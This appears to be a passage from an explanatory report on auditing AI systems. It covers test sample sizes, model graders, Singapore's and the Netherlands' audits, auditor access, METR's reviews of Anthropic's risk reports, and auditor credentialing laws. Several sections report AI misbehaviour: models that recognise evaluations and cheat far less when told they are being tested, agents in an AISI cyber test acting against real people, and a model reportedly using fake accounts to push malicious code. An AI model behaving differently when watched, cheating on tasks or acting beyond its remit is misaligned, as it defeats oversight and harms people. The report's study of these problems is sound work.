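Catching rare failures takes far larger tests than the Singapore publications suggest. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, testing it with 10,000 prompts gives only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance about 92,000. In a guest article in the pilot report, the co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts can catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeated the mistaken figure.

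### Using models as graders

People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so almost every tester in the pilot used a language model as a grader. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how the testing firm PRISM Eval tested AskMax, a Changi Airport chatbot that answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, shops and transport. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model graded each answer from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted 3 or more as a failure.

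Guardrails AI instead simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary customers on each topic. It used automated graders to look for invented facts, offensive language, and refusals to answer questions that the airport's own information covered. Such a refusal is the chatbot's equivalent of referring a valid claim. Testing for refusals matters because a chatbot that refused every question could get a perfect score on a test that looked only for harmful answers.

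The graders needed testing too. Guardrails AI adjusted them over three or four rounds until their decisions matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. People then reviewed a sample from each topic. According to IMDA, model graders can be inconsistent and may give longer answers higher scores, and an application sometimes scores badly because its grader is faulty. Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, warns that a grader may also be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own work.

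An auditor can check the model's grades in the same way as the insurer's assessors. Experts grade a random sample of answers without seeing the model's grades, and the auditor reports how often and in which direction the model's grades differ from the experts'. A grader that misses a third of the invented facts can make a system look more accurate than it is.

PRISM Eval also had no accepted pass mark for a public chatbot. It compared AskMax with ordinary language models, but AskMax had filters and a store of airport information, so the comparison was rough. The airport had to judge the results against its own expectations.

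### The sandbox that followed

In July 2025 the Foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, companies choose an outside tester and have three months to complete a case study, which they publish. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results are confidential and participants can decline to involve regulators. The organisers do not run the tests, and the rules do not provide for certification.

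The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. The latest group included a tool for legal research, a voice system for training medical students, and an accounting application that uses AI agents. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but the public can read a case study and learn how a chatbot was tested without learning whether it did well.

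### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Public auditors, who examine government on behalf of the public and parliament, can be more open. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published the results of its inspections of nine algorithms and named the agencies that used them. It had developed its criteria for *Understanding algorithms* (2021), because the government had no set of basic requirements. The Court linked each audit question to a risk, according to an extract published by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of public auditors. The severity of each risk depends on factors such as the quality of the data and the algorithm's effect on citizens.

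For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit looked for algorithms in current use that affected many people or businesses and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It included both simple and complex ones from different areas of government. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

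| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
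| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Failed: no agreement with the outside supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed: the same problem with its supplier, and the office could not verify the results itself |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get Covid support | Failed: weak IT controls |
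| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

The most common problem, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor who only tested outputs would have missed this, because a housing-benefit algorithm can give correct answers while a former employee is still able to change it. But weak access controls don't show that anyone received the wrong benefit.

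The passport office's failure bears more directly on whether a system does its job. The office relied on a supplier's algorithm to judge photographs and had no independent way to check the algorithm's accuracy. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination. If the algorithm rejected more photographs of some groups than of others, the office might not notice.

The Court considered that switching off an algorithm can carry risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

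Later audits by public auditors have mostly been broader. In October 2024 the Dutch auditors reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the national audit offices of Israel and eleven European countries examined how well prepared their governments were for AI, in a joint project coordinated by the Israeli office (SAI Israel, 2026). They compared countries using a shared list of more than 92 questions on nine topics, according to EUROSAI's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026).

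Surveys like these can show a parliament that hundreds of systems have gone unchecked, but not which of them make bad decisions. The 2022 audit is therefore a more useful example for an auditor who has to inspect a single system.

### Grading the findings

An inspection can produce dozens of findings, so the auditor has to tell readers which ones matter. Many auditors grade findings as high, medium or low, according to how much harm the problem could do and how likely it is. Counting errors isn't enough, because, as IMDA points out, an application with 99% accuracy may still be unacceptable if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. IMDA gives the example of Litmus, which tests chatbots for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation whatever the overall score.

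The findings on the claims tool might look like this:

| Finding | Grade and reason | Insurer's reply | Auditor's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven people can change the payment threshold, and two of them have left the company | High, because one change could quickly make the tested error rate irrelevant | Agrees, and will remove the two accounts this week | Check the access list and the log a month later |
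| 4% of the suitcase payments in the sample were wrong | Medium, because the tool met its overall limit but might not if suitcase claims increased | Says the limit applies to all payments together | Report the finding and the reply |
| The staff manual still describes version 4.1 | Low, because the missing changes do not affect how assessors decide claims | Will update it by December | Ask for the new manual |

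A written finding should cover what the auditor expected, what the auditor found, the cause, and the likely effect. The cause is easy to leave out, but without it the insurer may repair the wrong thing. The second finding could read:

> The insurer promises that fewer than 2% of automatic payments are wrong. The tool met this limit overall, but 12 of the 300 suitcase payments we sampled (4%) were wrong. In nine of the 12, the language model mistook an airline's letter about compensation for a receipt. If suitcase payments rose from a fifth of all payments to half, the tool would probably exceed the limit.

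### The auditee's answer

Before the report is final, the insurer should have a chance to correct mistakes in it. The auditor may have misread a file, or the claims department may have a receipt that the assessors never saw. But an auditee has a reason to challenge only the errors that count against it. In the sample of 500 payments, if the insurer persuaded the auditor to drop two of the six errors, the upper bound would fall from 2.4% to 1.8% and the system would pass instead of failing.

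To handle this fairly, the auditor can mix the disputed payments with some that the assessors accepted and ask a new assessor to judge them all without knowing which are which. If the new assessor also finds errors among the accepted payments, the auditor should extend the second review to the rest of the sample before changing the count.

The auditee can also accept the facts and reject the grade or the recommendation. The auditor should print the reply next to the finding, so that readers can judge it. In the Dutch case, the minister responsible for digital government promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations concerned. The Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to be at odds with the minister's intentions. From this, members of parliament would know which organisations to question first.

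An auditor should test a repair before accepting that it works. If the insurer rewrites the language model's instructions to stop it confusing letters with receipts, the auditor should retest phone claims as well as suitcase claims. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) found that changing a model's instructions can improve its performance on one task and worsen it on another. If the repair comes too late to be tested, the auditor should report only that the insurer says it has made the repair.

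## How much access does an auditor need, and how certain can the conclusion be?

The auditor of the claims tool can see almost everything that matters. The insurer opens its files, the bank confirms the transfers, and assessors can decide any claim again. An auditor of a frontier developer usually sees less and often has a harder question to answer. An auditor asking whether a model might cause a catastrophe has no past catastrophes to sample, the way the claims auditor can sample a quarter's claims, and so has to reason from indirect evidence. How much of that evidence the auditor can get depends on what the developer lets them see.

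### Kinds of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), uses the common terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The table below shows what each means for a chatbot, with a fourth row for evidence from outside the model.

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | What the auditor could learn |
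|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | How often the chatbot gives bad medical advice in response to test questions |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as the scores the model gives to each possible next word | Whether the model came close to giving a harmful answer |
| White-box | Examine, run and retrain the model, using its weights | Whether a little retraining brings back dangerous knowledge |
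| Documents, data and staff | Read training records and internal test results, and interview engineers | Whether the test questions were in the training data |

Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts them in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. The separation is useful because developers often grant one kind of access without the other.

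For example, the evaluation group METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. For ten business days, METR could query the model and read its written reasoning, but it had no access to the weights. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR based its assessment mainly on this information and on what it knew of earlier models, supplemented by its own tests.

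### Is querying enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system can't examine it rigorously. One reason is that nobody can try every input. Suppose a hiring chatbot mistreats applicants who mention a particular small town. An auditor who sends it 5,000 invented applications may never name that town. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to search for inputs that make the chatbot fail, which is usually much faster than guessing.

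An auditor who can only query a system also has trouble testing its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused it or a separate filter may have blocked the answer, and users would see the same thing either way. But anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter, so a government worried about theft needs to know whether the model itself refused.

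Good results can also mislead. A developer may have trained the model on questions like the auditor's, on purpose or by accident, and an auditor who sees only the answers may not notice. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the questions, and one with the weights can retrain the model briefly and test it again. If a model that refused every question about a poison answers them after an hour of retraining, it already had the knowledge.

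Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box methods are poor at finding causes. If an auditor asks a chatbot why it rejected an applicant, the chatbot will give a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it reached the decision.

Their argument is convincing for questions about what a model could do and why it behaves as it does, but weaker for questions about ordinary use, such as the claims tool's error rate, which an auditor can measure without examining the model's internals. White-box access also helps only people who can use it. Tools for interpreting a model's internal numbers are still imperfect, and an auditor with one week may learn more by talking to a frank engineer than by studying the weights.

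### Secrecy and security

Developers have two main reasons for limiting access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access. Some exist in any office, such as a stolen password, an accidental leak, or an account that stays open after the work ends. Others are specific to AI. An outsider could steal the model, tamper with it, find ways around its safety measures, or collect enough of its answers to rebuild some of its abilities in another model.

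Evaluators have had security problems of their own. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it paid access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information either time, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident during a cyber test, when AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

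These incidents are a reason to secure access, but not to refuse it. Hurel and colleagues propose matching the controls to the kind of access. In a matrix, they rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Many of the principles, such as giving people only the access their work requires and ending it on a set date, come from ordinary computer security.

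An auditor who needs to study a model's internal numbers might therefore work for two weeks on the developer's own computers, through an account that can't copy the weights and closes on the last day. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest letting auditors run white-box tests without handing them the model. Brundage and colleagues would show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then need a way to check that the summary left nothing out.

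Google supported the RUSI paper, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops behind it, which may help explain the paper's attention to developers' concerns. The paper could still help auditors, because a developer that agreed to use such a matrix and then refused a request would have to name the risk and explain why none of the controls was enough.

### Who sees the evidence?

An auditor with deep access may still be unable to show readers the evidence. In autumn 2026 METR had extensive access to non-public data when it examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and could state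 whether they depended on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

METR also could not settle every question with the access it had, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to put the evidence together.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

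### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier AI developer. The levels rise from an audit of one system in a fixed period to continuous verification of a whole company.

| Level | Duration and scope | Access and methods | What the auditor can rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
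| AAL-1 | A fixed period, mainly one system | Tests and some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Some errors in claims about that system, if the company is honest | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader look at risks across the company | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | More errors, including some that a test of one system would miss | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
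| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Most serious errors and some deception, but not all of it | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, across the company | Verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Deception serious enough to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The auditor's access should be proportionate to the audit's scope and the level of assurance sought. It can include the model's internals, training records, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records, and interviews. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, along with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review.

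Deception is harder to rule out than error. An auditor would find an honest mistake by repeating the insurer's calculations, but to catch payments deleted from the insurer's list, the auditor needs the bank's records, which the insurer doesn't control. A frontier developer keeps most of the relevant records itself, so to find a concealed training run, an auditor might need records from chip suppliers or data centres, and a reliable way to work out from them what the chips had been doing. The lack of such methods is one reason AAL-4 remains a research project. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and the companies themselves to fund that research, and the most advanced developers to take part in early trials.

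### How the levels compare with reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants' two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, describe the risk that a conclusion is wrong, whatever it is about. The AALs also rank how much of the company the auditor examined and how far the auditor had to trust it, so AAL-1 does not correspond to limited assurance, or AAL-4 to reasonable assurance. An auditor who checks 1,500 random payments can give reasonable assurance on the claims tool's error rate, even though the work covers one system in one quarter, as an AAL-1 audit would.

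AAL-4 also demands more than reasonable assurance does, because an AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out any deception that could change the conclusion. Under the IAASB's standard, practitioners must stay alert to deception, but they can normally accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, and they don't promise to rule out a well-organised fraud.

Reasonable assurance is also stricter because it requires suitable criteria. A higher AAL gives the auditor more evidence, but that alone doesn't ensure that two auditors would judge a claim like "our models are safe" the same way.

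### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July, including one it had not released. One section considers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acting on aims its developers did not intend could do great harm. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low.

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. It argued, for example, that the models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment it had missed. Some of these claims can back each other up, since a misaligned model might still lack the ability to do much damage, or monitoring might catch it. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that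 models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Three METR researchers reviewed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They did not test the models for the review or search the company's records, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions. The researchers began the work before the October agreement on employee-like access and expected later reviews to have different terms.

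Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This affects how long the conclusion holds, because an argument based on limited capabilities weakens with each stronger model, whereas safeguards that keep risk low might also work on a company's next model.

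Jurkovic and colleagues were blunt about the rest of the case, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a modest amount of extra access therefore lowered their opinion of a safeguard.

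A summary can make a review's conclusion sound more certain than it is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the review under a heading that says METR questions the report's methodology but "affirms" that risk is low. "Affirms" is a strong word here, because the reviewers were giving their best guess and doubted that the methods would reveal a higher risk.

### Was the review an assurance engagement?

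The review has some of the elements that the IAASB requires. It has a written report and three parties, if METR counts as the practitioner, Anthropic as the responsible party and the public as the intended users. The criteria are more doubtful. Anthropic defined its terms, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about where "low" ends.

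The evidence is clearly insufficient, because METR had only the company's own account. An insurance auditor who read the insurer's report on its claims tool but checked no payments would be in a similar position. Anthropic did not use its right of veto, but such a right is still hard to reconcile with independent assurance, because readers can't know about the reviews a company has vetoed.

Some critics doubt METR's independence more generally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties might have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but a professional code would also require it to address them.

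The review therefore does not meet the definition of an assurance engagement, and METR did not present it as one. It would not qualify as limited assurance either, because an accountant with the same doubts would have had to investigate further or decline to give a conclusion.

"Expert review" is a better name for it, and such reviews can be useful without giving assurance. In one earlier review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak. In another, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

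METR had much deeper access when it later reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The deeper access apparently did not change the broad conclusion about risk, but it let METR make a more specific claim about one of Anthropic's own thresholds, which is easier for Anthropic to answer and for others to follow up.

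### Is the tested model the one in service?

Even an auditor with excellent access may test a version of a model that customers never use, because developers usually invite evaluators in before release, while the model is still changing. METR (2026) completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using a snapshot, a copy saved at one point in development. In another report, METR calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic had not finished developing it. Further training could make a model safer or more dangerous, and the auditor's results would describe the earlier copy.

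An auditor with access to the developer's servers can check whether the model in service has the same weights as the tested one by comparing their digital fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from the files containing the weights. If the fingerprints match, the weights are identical. If they differ, the auditor knows only that something changed, since altering a single number produces a different code. The fingerprint doesn't cover filters, instructions or connected tools, so the auditor has to compare those separately.

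An auditor who can only send queries has to compare the models by their behaviour. Suppose the snapshot gave harmful answers to 4 of 1,000 test prompts, and the released version gives them to 15 of 1,000. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so the auditor should suspect that they differ. Similar results would be weaker evidence that they are the same, because two models can behave alike on 1,000 prompts and differently on others. A developer may also send some customers' requests to a different model, and an auditor testing from a few accounts might never reach it.

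The claims tool presents less of a problem, because its auditor samples payments that the tool made while it was in service.

### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Signs of this recognition may appear in the model's output or written reasoning, or only in its internal numbers. An auditor who can only query the model would miss the internal signs.

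Models now commonly recognize evaluations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to cheema, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal numbers and got 43% in its own tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Anthropic's figure measures something different from AISI's because it counts only cases in which the recognition seemed to shape a choice the model made.

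A test still gives the auditor good evidence if the model recognises it but behaves as it always does. The auditor therefore needs to know how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic publishes almost nothing on this.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows one way to measure how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. The researcher gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. But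 if a gap of this size is typical, an auditor who reported the 7% would badly underestimate cheating in unsupervised use.

If a model behaves well in all of 30,000 test prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on its failure rate, but only for situations that the model can't distinguish from those tests. The bound accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for differences between the sample and ordinary use, which a larger sample wouldn't correct.

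Models' ability to recognize tests also makes improvements in their behavior harder to explain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI compared models after AISI's cyber-testing incident and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly because recognition of tests might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment.

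Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, by measuring how behaviour changes when a model has stronger or weaker reasons to suspect a test, and by examining records of real use. The last is the most reliable, and the auditor of the claims tool uses it. For a frontier model, it requires access to the developer's logs and strong protection for users' privacy, and logs can't show how the model would behave in an emergency that hasn't happened yet. The problem is also getting harder. AISI researchers have tracked the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

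### How much assurance is possible now?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet audit the claims that matter most. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or just better at benchmarks.

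Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other researchers could then reach their own conclusions, and the public could see which evaluators do good work. Anthropic's redactions show that this will be difficult, because a company may most want to hide the evidence that its evaluators find most informative.

Brundage and colleagues want to start auditing now and improve the methods over time. They admit that the two highest levels cannot be reached yet, but recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for now. The METR reviews offer some support for this. With limited access, METR found two problems that a government official who had read only the company's reports would not have known about: one argument did not support its conclusion, and some of Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

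Cotra is right about broad claims. No auditor can currently give high assurance that a frontier model carries a low risk of catastrophe, because the criteria are too loose and a model can recognise the tests too easily. Strictly, an auditor can't give limited assurance either, since that also requires suitable criteria. But frontier developers make many narrower claims that an auditor could check today, for example that the weights in service are the ones the safety team tested, or that a second person approved every change to a filter. These resemble the insurer's claims about its payment threshold, and an auditor with access to the records might even give reasonable assurance on them.

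An audit report on a frontier developer could have two separate parts. The first would give assurance on, for example, whether the company monitored every training run in October. The second would give the auditor's judgement of catastrophic risk, with the reasons and main doubts, and make clear that this judgement carries no assurance.

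## Who is allowed and qualified to audit AI systems?

Checking whether a frontier developer monitored every training run in October mainly requires skill at testing records, while judging whether its models might cause a catastrophe requires understanding how they behave. Few people can do both, and in most places anyone can legally call themselves an AI auditor.

### The skills an audit needs

The auditors of the claims tool need to know about technical testing, audit method and insurance claims. A technical tester can test whether the language model gives different answers to the same question, or whether a model used as a grader misses errors. Someone trained in audit method will compare the insurer's list of payments with the bank's records before drawing a sample. Someone who knows claims will notice that an airline's letter about compensation is not a receipt.

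A team that lacks one of these skills can still write a convincing report. A machine-learning engineer with no audit training might run excellent tests on 500 files that the claims department picked, while an accountant with no technical training might draw a sound sample but rely on a faulty grader to score it. The pymetrics auditors recognised a similar gap in their team and narrowed their audit accordingly.

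Several professions are competing for the work. Accountants have long-established rules on evidence and independence, and a licensing board can discipline them. They usually have to bring in data scientists and must understand enough to judge their work. IT and security auditors already examine access rights and change logs, so they would quickly find a former employee who can still change a payment threshold. They have less practice checking whether a secure system gives correct answers.

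Specialist AI testers, such as METR and the firms in Singapore's pilot, know the most about how models fail. Many are small and new, and may have no outside body reviewing their work. Academics invent many of the methods and are used to publishing unwelcome results, but they depend on research funding and can't easily repeat an audit every year.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, but the point is hard to dispute. The practical solution is a mixed team, led by someone who knows which members should handle each question.

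### Certificates, accreditation and licences

Most buyers can't judge an auditor's skill, so they rely on someone else's judgement. A professional body can certify a person, usually after an exam, but people without the certificate may still do the work. An accreditation body can examine a firm, including its staff, procedures and conflicts of interest, and confirm that it is competent for a particular kind of work. A government can make it illegal to practise a profession without a licence, which it normally grants only to people who have shown that they are competent.

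Registration can look like a licence because practising without it may be illegal. But a government can register people without testing them.

The main AI audit credentials apply to different holders:

| Credential | Holder | What the holder needs | What a buyer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors | A person | An existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA, and a pass in an exam on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | Has this person tested a system like ours? |
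| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who are competent in AI, impartial procedures, and enough time for each audit | Can this body also measure whether our system works? |
| Authorisation for AIUC-1 | A firm that audits AI agents | Approval from AIUC | Does this firm know the field our agent works in? |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the least familiar of these because it applies to the bodies that certify how companies manage AI, which are further removed from the AI systems themselves. If the insurer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management, it hires a certification body, whose auditors might know a lot about factories but nothing about AI models. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI requirements to the general standard for such bodies, and a national accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets them. An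 accredited certifier should be able to tell a real risk assessment from a copied one, but it may never have measured an AI system's error rate.

AIUC's position is more awkward because it gains when more firms offer audits against its standard and also decides which firms are qualified to offer them. It would lose customers if its auditors did obviously poor work, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the approvals if a separate body made them.

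### California's register and verification organisations

California's governor signed the state's two AI audit laws on 9 September 2026. Legislators had rewritten both several times, so older accounts of the bills can be misleading. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the final text on CalMatters. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit.

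California's AB 1405 lets auditors register with a state agency without an exam, minimum experience or certifications. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore overstates the requirements when it describes California's two laws as creating a state licensing process. To register, auditors send the agency their contact details, the California laws they audit under, any certifications they hold, and a description of up to 500 words. They also send their standard operating procedure, which must name the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

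The law requires the members of each audit team to have, together, the knowledge and skills for the job. The auditor initially decides whether a team meets this requirement, and the agency may investigate after a complaint. The agency can also adopt further competence standards, so it may be able to tighten registration requirements without a new law.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against licensed accountants, who can follow their profession's standards instead of the law's list. Two firms that make the same mistake in testing a model could therefore answer to different bodies, and the accountants'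 board may know less about models.

The register covers only audits of compliance with state law, so an unregistered firm could probably still audit the insurer's own 2% promise. University researchers who test a chatbot from outside would apparently not have to register either. This keeps independent research free of the registration requirement, but it also lets an unregistered consultant keep selling a weak review as an "AI audit".

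The second law, SB 813, is closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations. It must consider whether applicants can assess a system's risks and justify their methods, whether they employ people with enough technical expertise, and whether they can stay free of the assessed company's control. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them that take account of failings such as false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

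The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and no company has to hire a designated organisation. The more ambitious June 2026 draft would have set up a commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that go well beyond it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law instead has the agency consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

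Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. For now, a company looking for an auditor will mainly get a list of names and, from designated organisations, some evidence of expertise.

### Illinois lets the developer choose

Illinois requires audits of some AI companies but has no list of approved auditors. Its law, SB 315, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, including whether they follow their own published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

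The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could apparently qualify by having hired such contractors. A new company founded by excellent safety researchers might have more trouble, because it would have little experience as an employer.

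Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements, and frontier safety has no equivalent yet. Auditors might therefore disagree about whether the phrase requires an accountant's opinion based on tested evidence or allows an expert review like METR's.

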